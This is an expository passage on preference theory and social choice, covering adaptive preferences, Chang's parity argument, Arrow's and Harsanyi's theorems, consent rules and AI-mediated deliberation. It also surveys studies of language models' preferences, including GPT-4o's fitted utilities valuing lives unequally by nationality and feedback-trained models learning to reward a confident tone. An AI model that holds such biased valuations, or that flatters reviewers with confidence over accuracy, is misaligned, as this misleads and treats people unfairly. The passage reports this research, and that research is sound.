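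### Wanting less because one has little

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person intending it. He distinguished this process from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, going without them counts as no loss under a method that considers only his present preferences.

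Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty, arguing that people who have been deprived for a long time often limit their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they are doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were a notably deprived group. The survey covered health rather than preferences, but it shows how far people's own accounts can differ from their circumstances.

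In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes meeting malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then began to demand clean water and electricity. A water authority that had surveyed them earlier might have concluded that they had other priorities.

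A defender of preferences can say that informed preferences would have given the right answer here, since the women changed their minds when they saw what was possible. Nussbaum agrees that informed desires are useful evidence, but she doesn't want to rely on them, because some people might accept deprivation even after learning about the alternatives. She starts from a list of central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy.

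Officials who have such a list may be tempted to ignore the people they are supposed to help. A man who loses the use of his legs and comes to love chess has also adapted his preferences, and it would be insulting to discount his love of chess for that reason. The philosopher Serene Khader has warned that outsiders may mistake a compromise made under bad conditions for a distorted preference. A woman who always eats last may know that she is hungry but think that a quarrel would be worse. A preference formed under deprivation is therefore worth investigating, and the best way to do so may be to offer the person something better and see whether she takes it.

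### Acting on a commitment

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen criticises economists for using a single ranking to represent a person's choices, her interests and her view of what ought to happen. He distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes someone feel sick and she helps to stop it, she acts from sympathy, partly for her own sake. If it does not make her feel worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something about it, she acts from commitment.

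A town resident would save 300 if the council built at site A. She knows nobody in the valley, and the flood would not upset her. She still votes for site B because she thinks the council has no right to take people's homes. An analyst who assumed that people vote for whatever benefits them would conclude that site B was better for her, even though it costs her 300.

Economists often reply that she does prefer site B, all things considered, and that a preference can include her moral views. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends this broad use of the word. This use is consistent, and the representation theorem allows it, but satisfying someone's preferences in this broad sense may not make her better off. If she would pay 50 to protect the valley, an analyst applying the Kaldor-Hicks test has to decide whether that 50 measures a benefit to her or her opinion about what the council owes to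 other people.

Sen proposed to represent more of this structure by also ranking the preference rankings a person might have. A smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking but wish she had the opposite preference. A ranking of options can express only her preference for smoking, but a ranking of possible preferences can express her wish. Sen's method is as formal as the original theory, so the objection shows that the usual formula includes too little, but not whether a richer one could include enough.

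### Neither better, worse nor equal

The representation theorem also fails if a person's preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank these. It is natural to suspect that she is simply indifferent, and the philosopher Ruth Chang is well known for an argument that this need not be so. It is called the small-improvement argument. With the householder's choice between the flat and the cottage, it runs:

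1. The flat is not better for her than the cottage, and the cottage is not better than the flat.
2. The flat with 500 in cash is better than the flat alone.
3. The flat with 500 in cash is still not better than the cottage.
4. If the flat and the cottage were equally good, anything better than the flat would also be better than the cottage.
5. Therefore the flat and the cottage are not equally good.

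If a person were exactly indifferent between two options, adding 500 to one would be enough to make them prefer it. Many people facing such a choice would still not prefer it. Chang concludes that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Joseph Raz, who used a similar argument, concluded that such options are incomparable.

Sceptics dispute step 3. They argue that one home may really be better even though the householder can't tell which, so she has no grounds for denying that an extra 500 makes the flat the better choice. This is plausible for homes, since nobody knows how a move will turn out, but less plausible for one of Chang's examples, a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. Someone who has tasted both and finds neither better may also find that a slightly more fragrant tea isn't better than the coffee. It is hard to say what fact about her own taste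 she has missed. John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague, so it is neither true nor false that the flat is better.

One can represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. The person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose the householder has two, one that gives more weight to convenience and one that gives more weight to quiet:

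| | Convenience first | Quiet first |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 | 4 |
| Flat with 500 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Cottage | 5 | 7 |
| Caravan | 2 | 1 |

Both functions rank the flat with 500 above the flat alone, and both put the caravan last. They rank the flat and the cottage differently, and adding 500 does not remove the difference, so the table reproduces every step of the argument. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved more generally in 2004 that a set of expected-utility functions can represent preferences among lotteries even if they are incomplete, provided they satisfy the other axioms in a suitably strong form. Broome can use this method too, since each function can stand for one way of making "better" precise.

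Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention other representations, including utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. Intervals can lose information. If the flat's utility runs from 4 to 8, the utility of the flat with 500 runs from 4.1 to 8.1. Because these intervals overlap, a rule that ranks one option above another only when its whole interval is higher would not rank the flat with 500 above the flat alone.

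A person with incomplete preferences also needs to be careful when making a series of choices. The householder might swap the flat plus 500 for the cottage, since the cottage is no worse, and later swap the cottage for the flat alone. She would have lost 500 for nothing. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse, so having complete preferences is not the only protection against such losses.

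So when the council asks a householder for the lowest price she would accept, she may not have one exact figure in mind. She might be sure that she would refuse 200,000 and accept 2 million, but have no settled preference at many prices in between. If an official presses her for a number, she will probably give one, and the council's records will make it look as though she had known it all along.

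### Preferences as a target for AI

Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then fit a function to these choices and train the model to score well on it. The standard assumption is that a person chooses better options more often, but not always. In symbols, the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to:

exp(β × *EU*(*c*))

Here β represents how reliably the person chooses the better option. If two answers have utilities of 1 and 0, she picks the better one 50 per cent of the time when β is 0, about 73 per cent when it is 1, and over 99 per cent when it is 5. The parameter accounts for random slips but not for mistakes that lean in one direction, so if reviewers tend to be impressed by a confident tone, the fitted function will reward confidence.

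Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the broader "preferentist" view that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies people's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and propose modelling this process in stages. The householder would first assess each home separately for quiet, cost and distance from her mother. She would then weigh these against one another as far as she could, leaving some options unranked, and then decide. A system that knew why she preferred the cottage could better predict whether she would like a home she had never seen.

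Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to change the goal. They argue that an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people with a stake in those standards should agree on them. Developers could still use comparisons between answers as evidence, but asking which answer a good assistant would give is different from asking which answer someone likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods often fail to separate such questions.

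A later survey supports their account of the field. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9 per cent treated principles as the basis of values.

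Smart and colleagues' method probably made preferences look somewhat more dominant than they are, because the sample came from papers that cite four influential works, at least three of which are about learning from human preferences or feedback. Their readers agreed about 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 53 per cent on whether its idea of values was "thin" or "thick" (tied to a social context). A paper can also use preferences as evidence about values without claiming that preferences and values are the same.

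### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the representation theorem to language models themselves. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and the model had to choose one by answering "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times and reversed the order of the options to cancel any bias towards one letter.

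They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these to the answers using the formula:

*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose *x* about 76 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences.

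The fit improved as models became larger. Among the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of triples showed circular preferences, compared with the quarter that coin tosses would produce. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's, for example, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged "in a meaningful sense".

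The exchange rates may depend heavily on how the question was asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral point, but chose "no preference" for every pair when there was one. They tested one model and scored its answers differently from Mazeika and colleagues, and a neutral answer might reflect training to sound impartial. Still, a test without a neutral option cannot rule out that the model would have chosen one.

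Mazeika and colleagues make some allowance for indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever came first. It consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They interpret "always pick A" as expressing indifference, and averaging the two orders turns it into a 50–50 preference. But Chang's argument shows that the car and the $3,000 might be unranked rather than equal. To tell which, one would have to add a small amount to the money, perhaps $50, and see whether the model then consistently took it. An increase to $10,000 is too large to distinguish the two cases.

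Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test closer to this. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should choose it at least as often. Across 16 model configurations, this held for an average of only 59.5 per cent of the seven-version sequences, although the models picked the better version about 97 per cent of the time when comparing two versions directly. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. GPT-5.4 scored 41.3 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1 per cent. Letting them reason first raised these figures to 58.6 and 74.3 per cent.

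Most of the sequences rose overall, but the test is strict and counts one small dip in seven steps as a failure. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people find values hard to compare. If two outcomes are on a par, choosing one today and the other after a slight improvement may be arbitrary without being incoherent. These results therefore do not show that the models' answers lack order, though they weaken the claim that the order becomes steadily more exact as models grow.

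Coherent answers might still have little to do with what a model wants. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues mainly studied what models say they prefer, not what they choose when the choice has effects. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their work. They first confirmed that fitted utilities predicted the stated choices of seven models with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition.

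When a model worked for an outcome it had ranked highly, the result beat its work for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because simply urging them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 per cent of the time. A person can also prefer an outcome without working harder for it, particularly if she doubts the sponsor's promise. But if her stated preferences never affected her effort in these tasks, we would hesitate to call those preferences wants.

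People also use language models to estimate what other people want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied systems that read a person's description of her preferences and estimate quantities such as how much she would pay for a flight. Across six models, and examples with flights, apartments and hotels, no single utility function could closely reproduce the estimates. A booking program that relied on them might therefore recommend different flights to the same traveller depending on which comparisons it asked the model to make.

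## Can a rule find out what a group of people wants?

Even if every resident knew her preferences and reported them honestly, the council would still need an aggregation rule, a method that turns many people's preferences or votes into one ranking or decision. Majority voting is the most familiar such rule, and it works well with two options, but with three it may not produce a ranking.

### A majority against every option

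Suppose three voters are choosing between a reservoir at site A, one at site B and none at all. Voter 1 wants a reservoir built as cheaply as possible. Voter 2 also wants one, but would rather go without than flood people's homes. Voter 3 thinks the town already has enough water but, if the town does build, wants it to spend as little as possible.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
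|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | Nothing |
| Voter 2 | B | Nothing | A |
| Voter 3 | Nothing | A | B |

Each voter's ranking is coherent. But voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to doing nothing, and voters 2 and 3 prefer doing nothing to A. Whatever the council chooses, two of the three voters would prefer a different option. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

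Committees often vote on two options at a time, and here the order decides the result. If the council first compares A with B, A wins and then loses to building nothing. If it first compares B with building nothing, B wins and then loses to A. If it first compares A with building nothing, building nothing wins and then loses to B. A chair who knew the rankings could get any of the three results just by choosing the order.

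### Arrow's theorem

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether another rule could do better. He considered rules that take people's rankings of a fixed set of options and return one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works whatever rankings people have.
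- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking agrees.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options.

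The three voters help to explain why. Suppose a rule ranks B above nothing, as voters 1 and 2 do. (Otherwise voter 3 alone could block what they both prefer.) Wherever the rule then places A, one voter prevails against the other two. If it ranks B above A, it follows voter 2 alone, because the others prefer A to B. If it ranks A at least as high as B, then A is also above nothing, which only voter 1 wants.

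A voter who has this power over one pair has it over every pair. Suppose voter 1 prevails on A against nothing, and he ranks A first, nothing second and B last, while the other two voters put nothing first. The rule ranks A above nothing because voter 1 prevails on that pair, and B below nothing because everyone does. It must therefore rank A above B, however the other two rank A and B. Independence means that no other preferences can affect how the rule ranks A and B, so voter 1 always prevails on that pair. Repeating this step shows that he prevails on all the remaining pairs too, so he is a dictator.

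People have to give something up to get a usable rule, and relaxing the requirement that the rule produce a ranking helps less than they might hope. Suppose ties need not carry over, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules that then meet the other conditions are what he called liberum veto oligarchies, in which a fixed group decides whenever its members agree, and each member can block any result that goes against his own preference.

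Another way out is to give up unrestricted domain, which is reasonable if people's preferences have a common pattern. Suppose the council has settled on site B and must choose a low, medium or high dam. Each voter has a favourite height and likes the others less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then always produces a ranking if the number of voters is odd, and that the winner is the median voter's favourite. With three options that fit this pattern, nobody ranks the middle one last. The choice between A, B and nothing does not fit the pattern, because each option is somebody's last choice. The encyclopedia cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to such a pattern.

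The Borda count violates independence. Suppose there is also a site C, and an option gets four points for each first place, three for each second, and so on. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C, nothing, and the other two rank them B, A, C, nothing. B wins by 11 points to 10. If voter 1 moves B to the bottom of his list, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before. Voter 1 could therefore get his favourite by lying. Borda is said to have replied to this objection that his method was intended for honest people.

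People can also give the rule more information. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade the options, for example as good, acceptable or bad, instead of ranking them. With an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grade satisfies Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But this requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one person's "acceptable" may be another's "good", a result similar to Arrow's applies.

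Amartya Sen found that a rule cannot avoid the impossibility just by using how strongly each person prefers one option to another. It must also be able to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Arrow had left out such comparisons because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued that anyone who accepts expected-utility theory has good reason to add. The theorem that Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, presented has three premises:

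1. Each person's preferences among risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.

It follows that the group ranks prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

A coin toss shows why the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose one plan gives a householder 10 units of utility and a town resident 0, and a second plan does the reverse. If the council tosses a coin to choose between them, each person expects 5. A third plan gives each person 5 for certain. Both people are indifferent between the toss and the third plan, so by premise 3 the group is indifferent too. By premise 2, the group values the toss at the average of the first two plans, so it must value the third plan at that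 average too, with no bonus for equality. The same reasoning applies to every mixture of plans, and only a weighted sum has this property.

The theorem does not determine the weights. A utility function that scores a householder's options from 0 to 1 represents her preferences as well as one that scores them from 0 to 100, so giving everyone a weight of 1 means nothing until their utilities are on a common scale. Harsanyi also imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society, which gives everyone the same weight. But the observer still has to compare being a householder with being a town resident.

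Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, doubted that the result supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) summarises the objection that utilitarianism needs a measure of how much better off people are, but expected-utility theory supplies only a ranking. Suppose two people are cautious, so that the utility each gets from a level of well-being is its square root. One plan gives each a well-being of 1, and another gives one of them 4 and the other 0. The utilities add up to 2 under both plans, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights treats them as equally good. But total well-being is 2 under the first plan and 4 under the second, so a utilitarian would choose the second.

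The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She denies that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning of its own that utility might fail to match. The example seems to assume such a meaning, since nobody has explained how to find out that a person's well-being is 4 rather than 2. But this defence will not satisfy people who think that some losses are plainly larger than others, whatever risks anyone would take to avoid them.

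Harsanyi's premises also exclude some moral views. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that one premise, continuity, rules out any good that is infinitely more valuable than another. A council that gives refusals absolute priority over money therefore rejects continuity. The theorem also applies only when probabilities are objective or people agree on them. If the householders and the town disagree about how likely a dam is to fail, the theorem does not show how to combine their preferences.

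John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, where the people who lose may not be the people who benefit. The households would lose their homes so that other people could save 300 each.

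Even if the households are given more weight, enough small savings would still outweigh their losses, just as a large enough surplus outweighs any finite penalty for refusals. But Harsanyi gave a proof, so anyone who rejects his conclusion must also reject one of his premises. Many egalitarians reject the second premise, that a fair society must treat risks to different people as a prudent person treats risks to herself.

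### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that weak Pareto can conflict with even a very small amount of individual liberty. The conflict arises even though weak Pareto applies only when everyone agrees, which makes it look like the safest of Arrow's conditions.

His example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants most of all for nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants most of all for Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good. Failing that, Lewd wants to read it himself, and he thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

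A liberal thinks each man should decide whether he reads the book. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude's preference should settle it, so nobody should. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd's preference should settle it, so Lewd should. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so weak Pareto requires the group to rank these two options the same way. The result is another cycle:

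Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads

Sen proved that no rule can avoid such conflicts for all possible preferences if it respects unanimity and lets at least two people each settle one choice of their own.

Prude and Lewd could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book. Each would be exercising his rights, and both would get an outcome they prefer. But somebody would have to check that Prude was reading, and a liberal may not want to enforce such a contract. Robert Nozick thought the mistake was to treat rights as part of a social ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first, and society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. Lewd then reads the book, although both men would have preferred Prude to read it, which leaves them in much the same position as the two suspects who both confessed.

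Sen was more willing to limit the authority of unanimous preferences. Both men's rankings depend largely on what each wants the other to do, and it is hard to see why agreement of this kind should override a person's choice of what to read. A rule that uses only the rankings has no way to separate meddling from a person's concern for his own life.

### The discursive dilemma

Groups often have to give reasons for their decisions. Kornhauser and Sager's *The Many as One* describes a case in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

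| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, and a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability, but a majority also thinks the defendant is not liable. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on the conditions and deduces the verdict, but wins if it votes on the verdict directly. In the second case, the court cannot justify its decision with reasons that a majority accepts. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the "discursive dilemma".

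Pettit thinks the reasons should prevail. In his view, a group may impose something on its members only if it has committed itself to principles that require doing so and the members have had a chance to contest those principles. Kornhauser and Sager reply that this depends on what the group is deciding. They imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa both want the better food, but Patricia thinks the bistro has it and Lisa thinks the rib restaurant does. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is nearer.

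If the three people voted on reasons, they would choose food over convenience by two to one, and then the rib restaurant's food by two to one. But Patricia and Jane both want the bistro, and it would be absurd to tell Jane that her reason does not count. Kornhauser and Sager explain this by distinguishing preferences, on which each person has the final say, from judgments, which can be right or wrong by some outside standard.

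The distinction between judgment and preference helps, but the council's decision involves both. Councillors must judge whether the ground at site A is safe, while how much a resident wants lower taxes is a preference. A councillor who votes against A because she thinks the ground is unsafe could be mistaken, so she should want to hear the geologist's reply. One who votes against it because she loves the valley can't be mistaken in the same way, but a single ballot would count both votes alike.

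### Is there a will of the people?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued from such results that an election's outcome depends on the voting method and on manipulation as well as on what voters want, so nobody can interpret it as the will of the people. He thought the main point of elections was to let voters remove officials.

Different methods can indeed give different winners even when there is no cycle. Suppose 100 people vote:

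| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | Nothing |
| 35 | Nothing | B | A |
| 25 | B | Nothing | A |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the council builds at A. If the top two options go to a second round, B drops out and building nothing beats A by 60 votes to 40. If the council compares every pair, B wins, beating A by 60 to 40 and building nothing by 65 to 35.

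In this case B seems to have the best claim to be what the voters want, since a majority prefers it to each alternative. Riker would say that no method has a better claim than the others to reveal what voters want. But methods may disagree because some of them leave out relevant information. The first method, for example, doesn't count second choices.

The argument is stronger when there is a cycle, because then no option has this advantage. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare in practice. He re-examined the historical cases Riker had used, including disputes over slavery before the American Civil War, and argued that the evidence did not show the cycles Riker claimed.

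With three options, cycles are uncommon even when preferences are random. If three voters each rank the options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. With a very large number of voters, the figure is about 9 per cent, and it rises as more options are added. Real preferences are not random, and cycles are less likely when voters share an idea of which options are moderate and which are extreme.

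Mackie also criticises Arrow's independence condition. He sees no reason to consider how voters ranked Abraham Lincoln when asking whether they preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush in the American presidential election of 2000. But Arrow's condition also excludes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. Mackie thinks the condition is appealing because of cases like Lincoln's rather than cases like Nader's.

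His reply refutes the claim that a popular will never exists, but cycles are common in some kinds of decision. Suppose three districts vote on how to share the 30 million that site A would save. An equal split of 10 million each loses to one that gives the first two districts 15 million each. That loses to a split of 20 million, nothing and 10 million, which the first and third districts prefer. Any division can lose to another in this way, so none can be called the one that the people want. A council that claims to know what the town wants should therefore check that its favoured option beats each of the others, not just that it won a vote.

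### Rules that require consent

A clear majority for site A would not mean that the households had consented. Some theorists have tried to build consent into the rule. In *Between Liberalism and Democracy* (2003), Dov Samet and David Schmeidler studied rules for deciding which members of a group qualify for something, based on each member's yes-or-no opinion of every member, including herself.

Suppose the 40 householders in the valley each send one person to decide who will serve in a volunteer fire crew. Under a consent rule, a person who wants to serve joins if at least *s* people, including her, say she should. A person who does not want to serve stays out if at least *t* people, including her, say she should stay out. If *s* and *t* are both 1, each person decides for herself. If *s* is 11 and *t* is 1, a volunteer needs the support of 10 others, but nobody has to serve against her will.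 If *t* is 21, a person who does not want to serve needs 20 others to support her refusal.

Samet and Schmeidler require *s* + *t* to be no more than *n* + 2, where *n* is the size of the group. Otherwise, a person could sometimes get into the crew by saying she did not want to join. They proved that consent rules are the only ones that meet three conditions: extra support never harms anyone's chances, the decision about each person depends only on opinions about her, and the rule does not favour anyone by name. The two numbers therefore set precisely where a rule falls between individual liberty and majority rule. But the method decides each person's case separately, so it does not suit the council's decision about the valley, which cannot be flooded for some households and not for others.

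*Where Should Society Draw the Line* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) models decisions about shared options. Each voter scores the options and marks those she finds acceptable. The rule then returns the options that have "collective consent", which could be all, some or none of them, and people choose among these later. The paper proposes three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

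The simplest rule admits every option that a fixed share of voters accept, such as half. But this share does not reveal whether the objectors are scattered people with mild doubts or a united group that hates the option. To protect such a group, Dong and colleagues adapt the "proportional veto core", an idea of the economist Hervé Moulin. A group *S* of the *n* voters can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and:

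share of options that every member prefers to it > 1 − |*S*| / *n*

Here |*S*| is the number of people in the group. Suppose 100 people consider five sites. Sixty accept site A, and the other 40 find it unacceptable and rank it last. Site A passes a majority test, but the 40 can block it because they prefer four of the five sites to A, and 4/5 = 0.8 is more than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A group whose members all rank A last needs at least 21 people to block it.

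This rule protects minorities but can admit options that hardly anyone accepts, because objectors who disagree about everything else may be unable to form a blocking group. Doubling everyone's veto power would ensure that each admitted option had majority support, but it would double the power of the smallest groups too. In the example, 11 people could block site A. The researchers prefer to divide the size of the blocking group by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the number of voters. If everyone outside the group accepts site A, blocking it takes 17 people. Small groups gain little extra power under this version, and a majority can always block an option it finds unacceptable.

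For the third reason, they compare options in pairs. If some options are acceptable to everyone, only those remain. Combining this comparison with the adjusted veto satisfies all three principles.

They tested the rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people judged four AI-generated answers to an ethical question. A simple majority test failed their standard of minority protection in 50 of these cases, and the original veto rule admitted an answer that fewer than half the people accepted in 52. The adjusted rule avoided both problems in every case. The proofs guaranteed this, so the more informative result is that the conflicts occur in people's actual judgments. The researchers assume that voters answer truthfully and leave open how much anyone could gain by lying.

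The word "consent" could mislead a council that adopted this model. Suppose the 40 households contain 100 of the town's 100,000 voters. Even if all 100 ranked site A last of five, they would be far too few to block it. Blocking it would take more than a fifth of the electorate under the original rule and more than a sixth under the adjusted one. The model protects large minorities from majorities, but one person's refusal has almost no effect in a large group. The researchers say readers may substitute "approval" for "consent" without misunderstanding the model. A council could give votes only to the people in the valley, but it would first have to decide whose agreement it needed.

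### AI-assisted deliberation

Arrow's voters rank a fixed list of options, but people who disagree often look for a new option. Voters caught in the cycle over A, B and nothing might all agree to mend the leaking pipes first and reconsider the reservoir in five years. Finding such proposals takes discussion, which is slow and hard to organise for large groups.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a system they named the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, who thought that agreement would emerge when rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system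 combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the leading statements. The members then rank these themselves and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions for another vote.

The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 participants received some training in writing group statements and competed with the system for a bonus. Participants preferred the system's statements 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals. Their statements were also shorter on average, but members still endorsed the system's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

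Tessler and colleagues also asked people for their views before and after the mediation. They measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split four to one scored 60. This difference grew by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not increase among people who only read one another's opinions, so something about the mediation seems to have mattered.

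The researchers estimated the minority's influence from a numerical analysis of the text. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the criticisms. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. In a separate trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, there was some evidence of a shared shift on five of nine questions. For example, support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change.

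A statement that everyone endorses may still leave the decision open. All the residents might agree that the town needs a secure water supply and should treat the valley fairly, without agreeing on a site. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. They also warn that the system does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

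In a 2026 essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, Tessler and others return to the subject and describe the system as a simulated election, in which a prediction of each person's ranking replaces their vote. If the model predicts the preferences of articulate people more accurately than those of people who write in non-standard English, the result could be biased even if the predicted rankings are counted fairly. A council could choose a voting rule that gave minorities more weight, but that would not correct wrong predictions of what they wanted.

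Later work suggests that the earlier result may not carry over from five people to a thousand. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025) tested how well language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI changes life. Every model represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than the others. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the models wrote summaries rather than statements that a group had criticised and revised.

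People also have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores delegating this work to AI representatives. A householder's representative would have to predict her response to proposals she had never seen. If it accepted one for her, the council would have something closer to hypothetical consent than to her agreement.

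*Computation and Deliberation*, a response in Communications of the ACM to the Habermas Machine study, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation. Simulated deliberation may also get the result wrong. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of language models re-enacting a human discussion agree more than the people did. A council that consulted simulated residents could therefore report a consensus on site A that the real residents would not have reached.

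## Does it matter who decides, if the result is the same?

Suppose the council has a program that predicts exactly how every resident would vote in a referendum on the reservoir, after as much discussion as they wanted. Nobody could then complain that the simulated residents were inaccurate. The program predicts that 54 per cent would choose site B, so the council builds there without holding the referendum. The town gets the same reservoir, in the same place and at the same cost, as it would have if residents had voted.

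The council would need a rule for counting votes whether they were predicted or real. With predicted votes, however, the residents would not have made the decision.

In private life, a correct guess that someone would agree does not count as consent. Philosophers disagree about whether public decisions are similar.

### If only results count

The philosopher Richard Arneson holds that people should judge political systems by their results and that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. On this view, a referendum is a means of reaching good decisions, and a council that can make the same decisions more cheaply loses nothing by not holding one.

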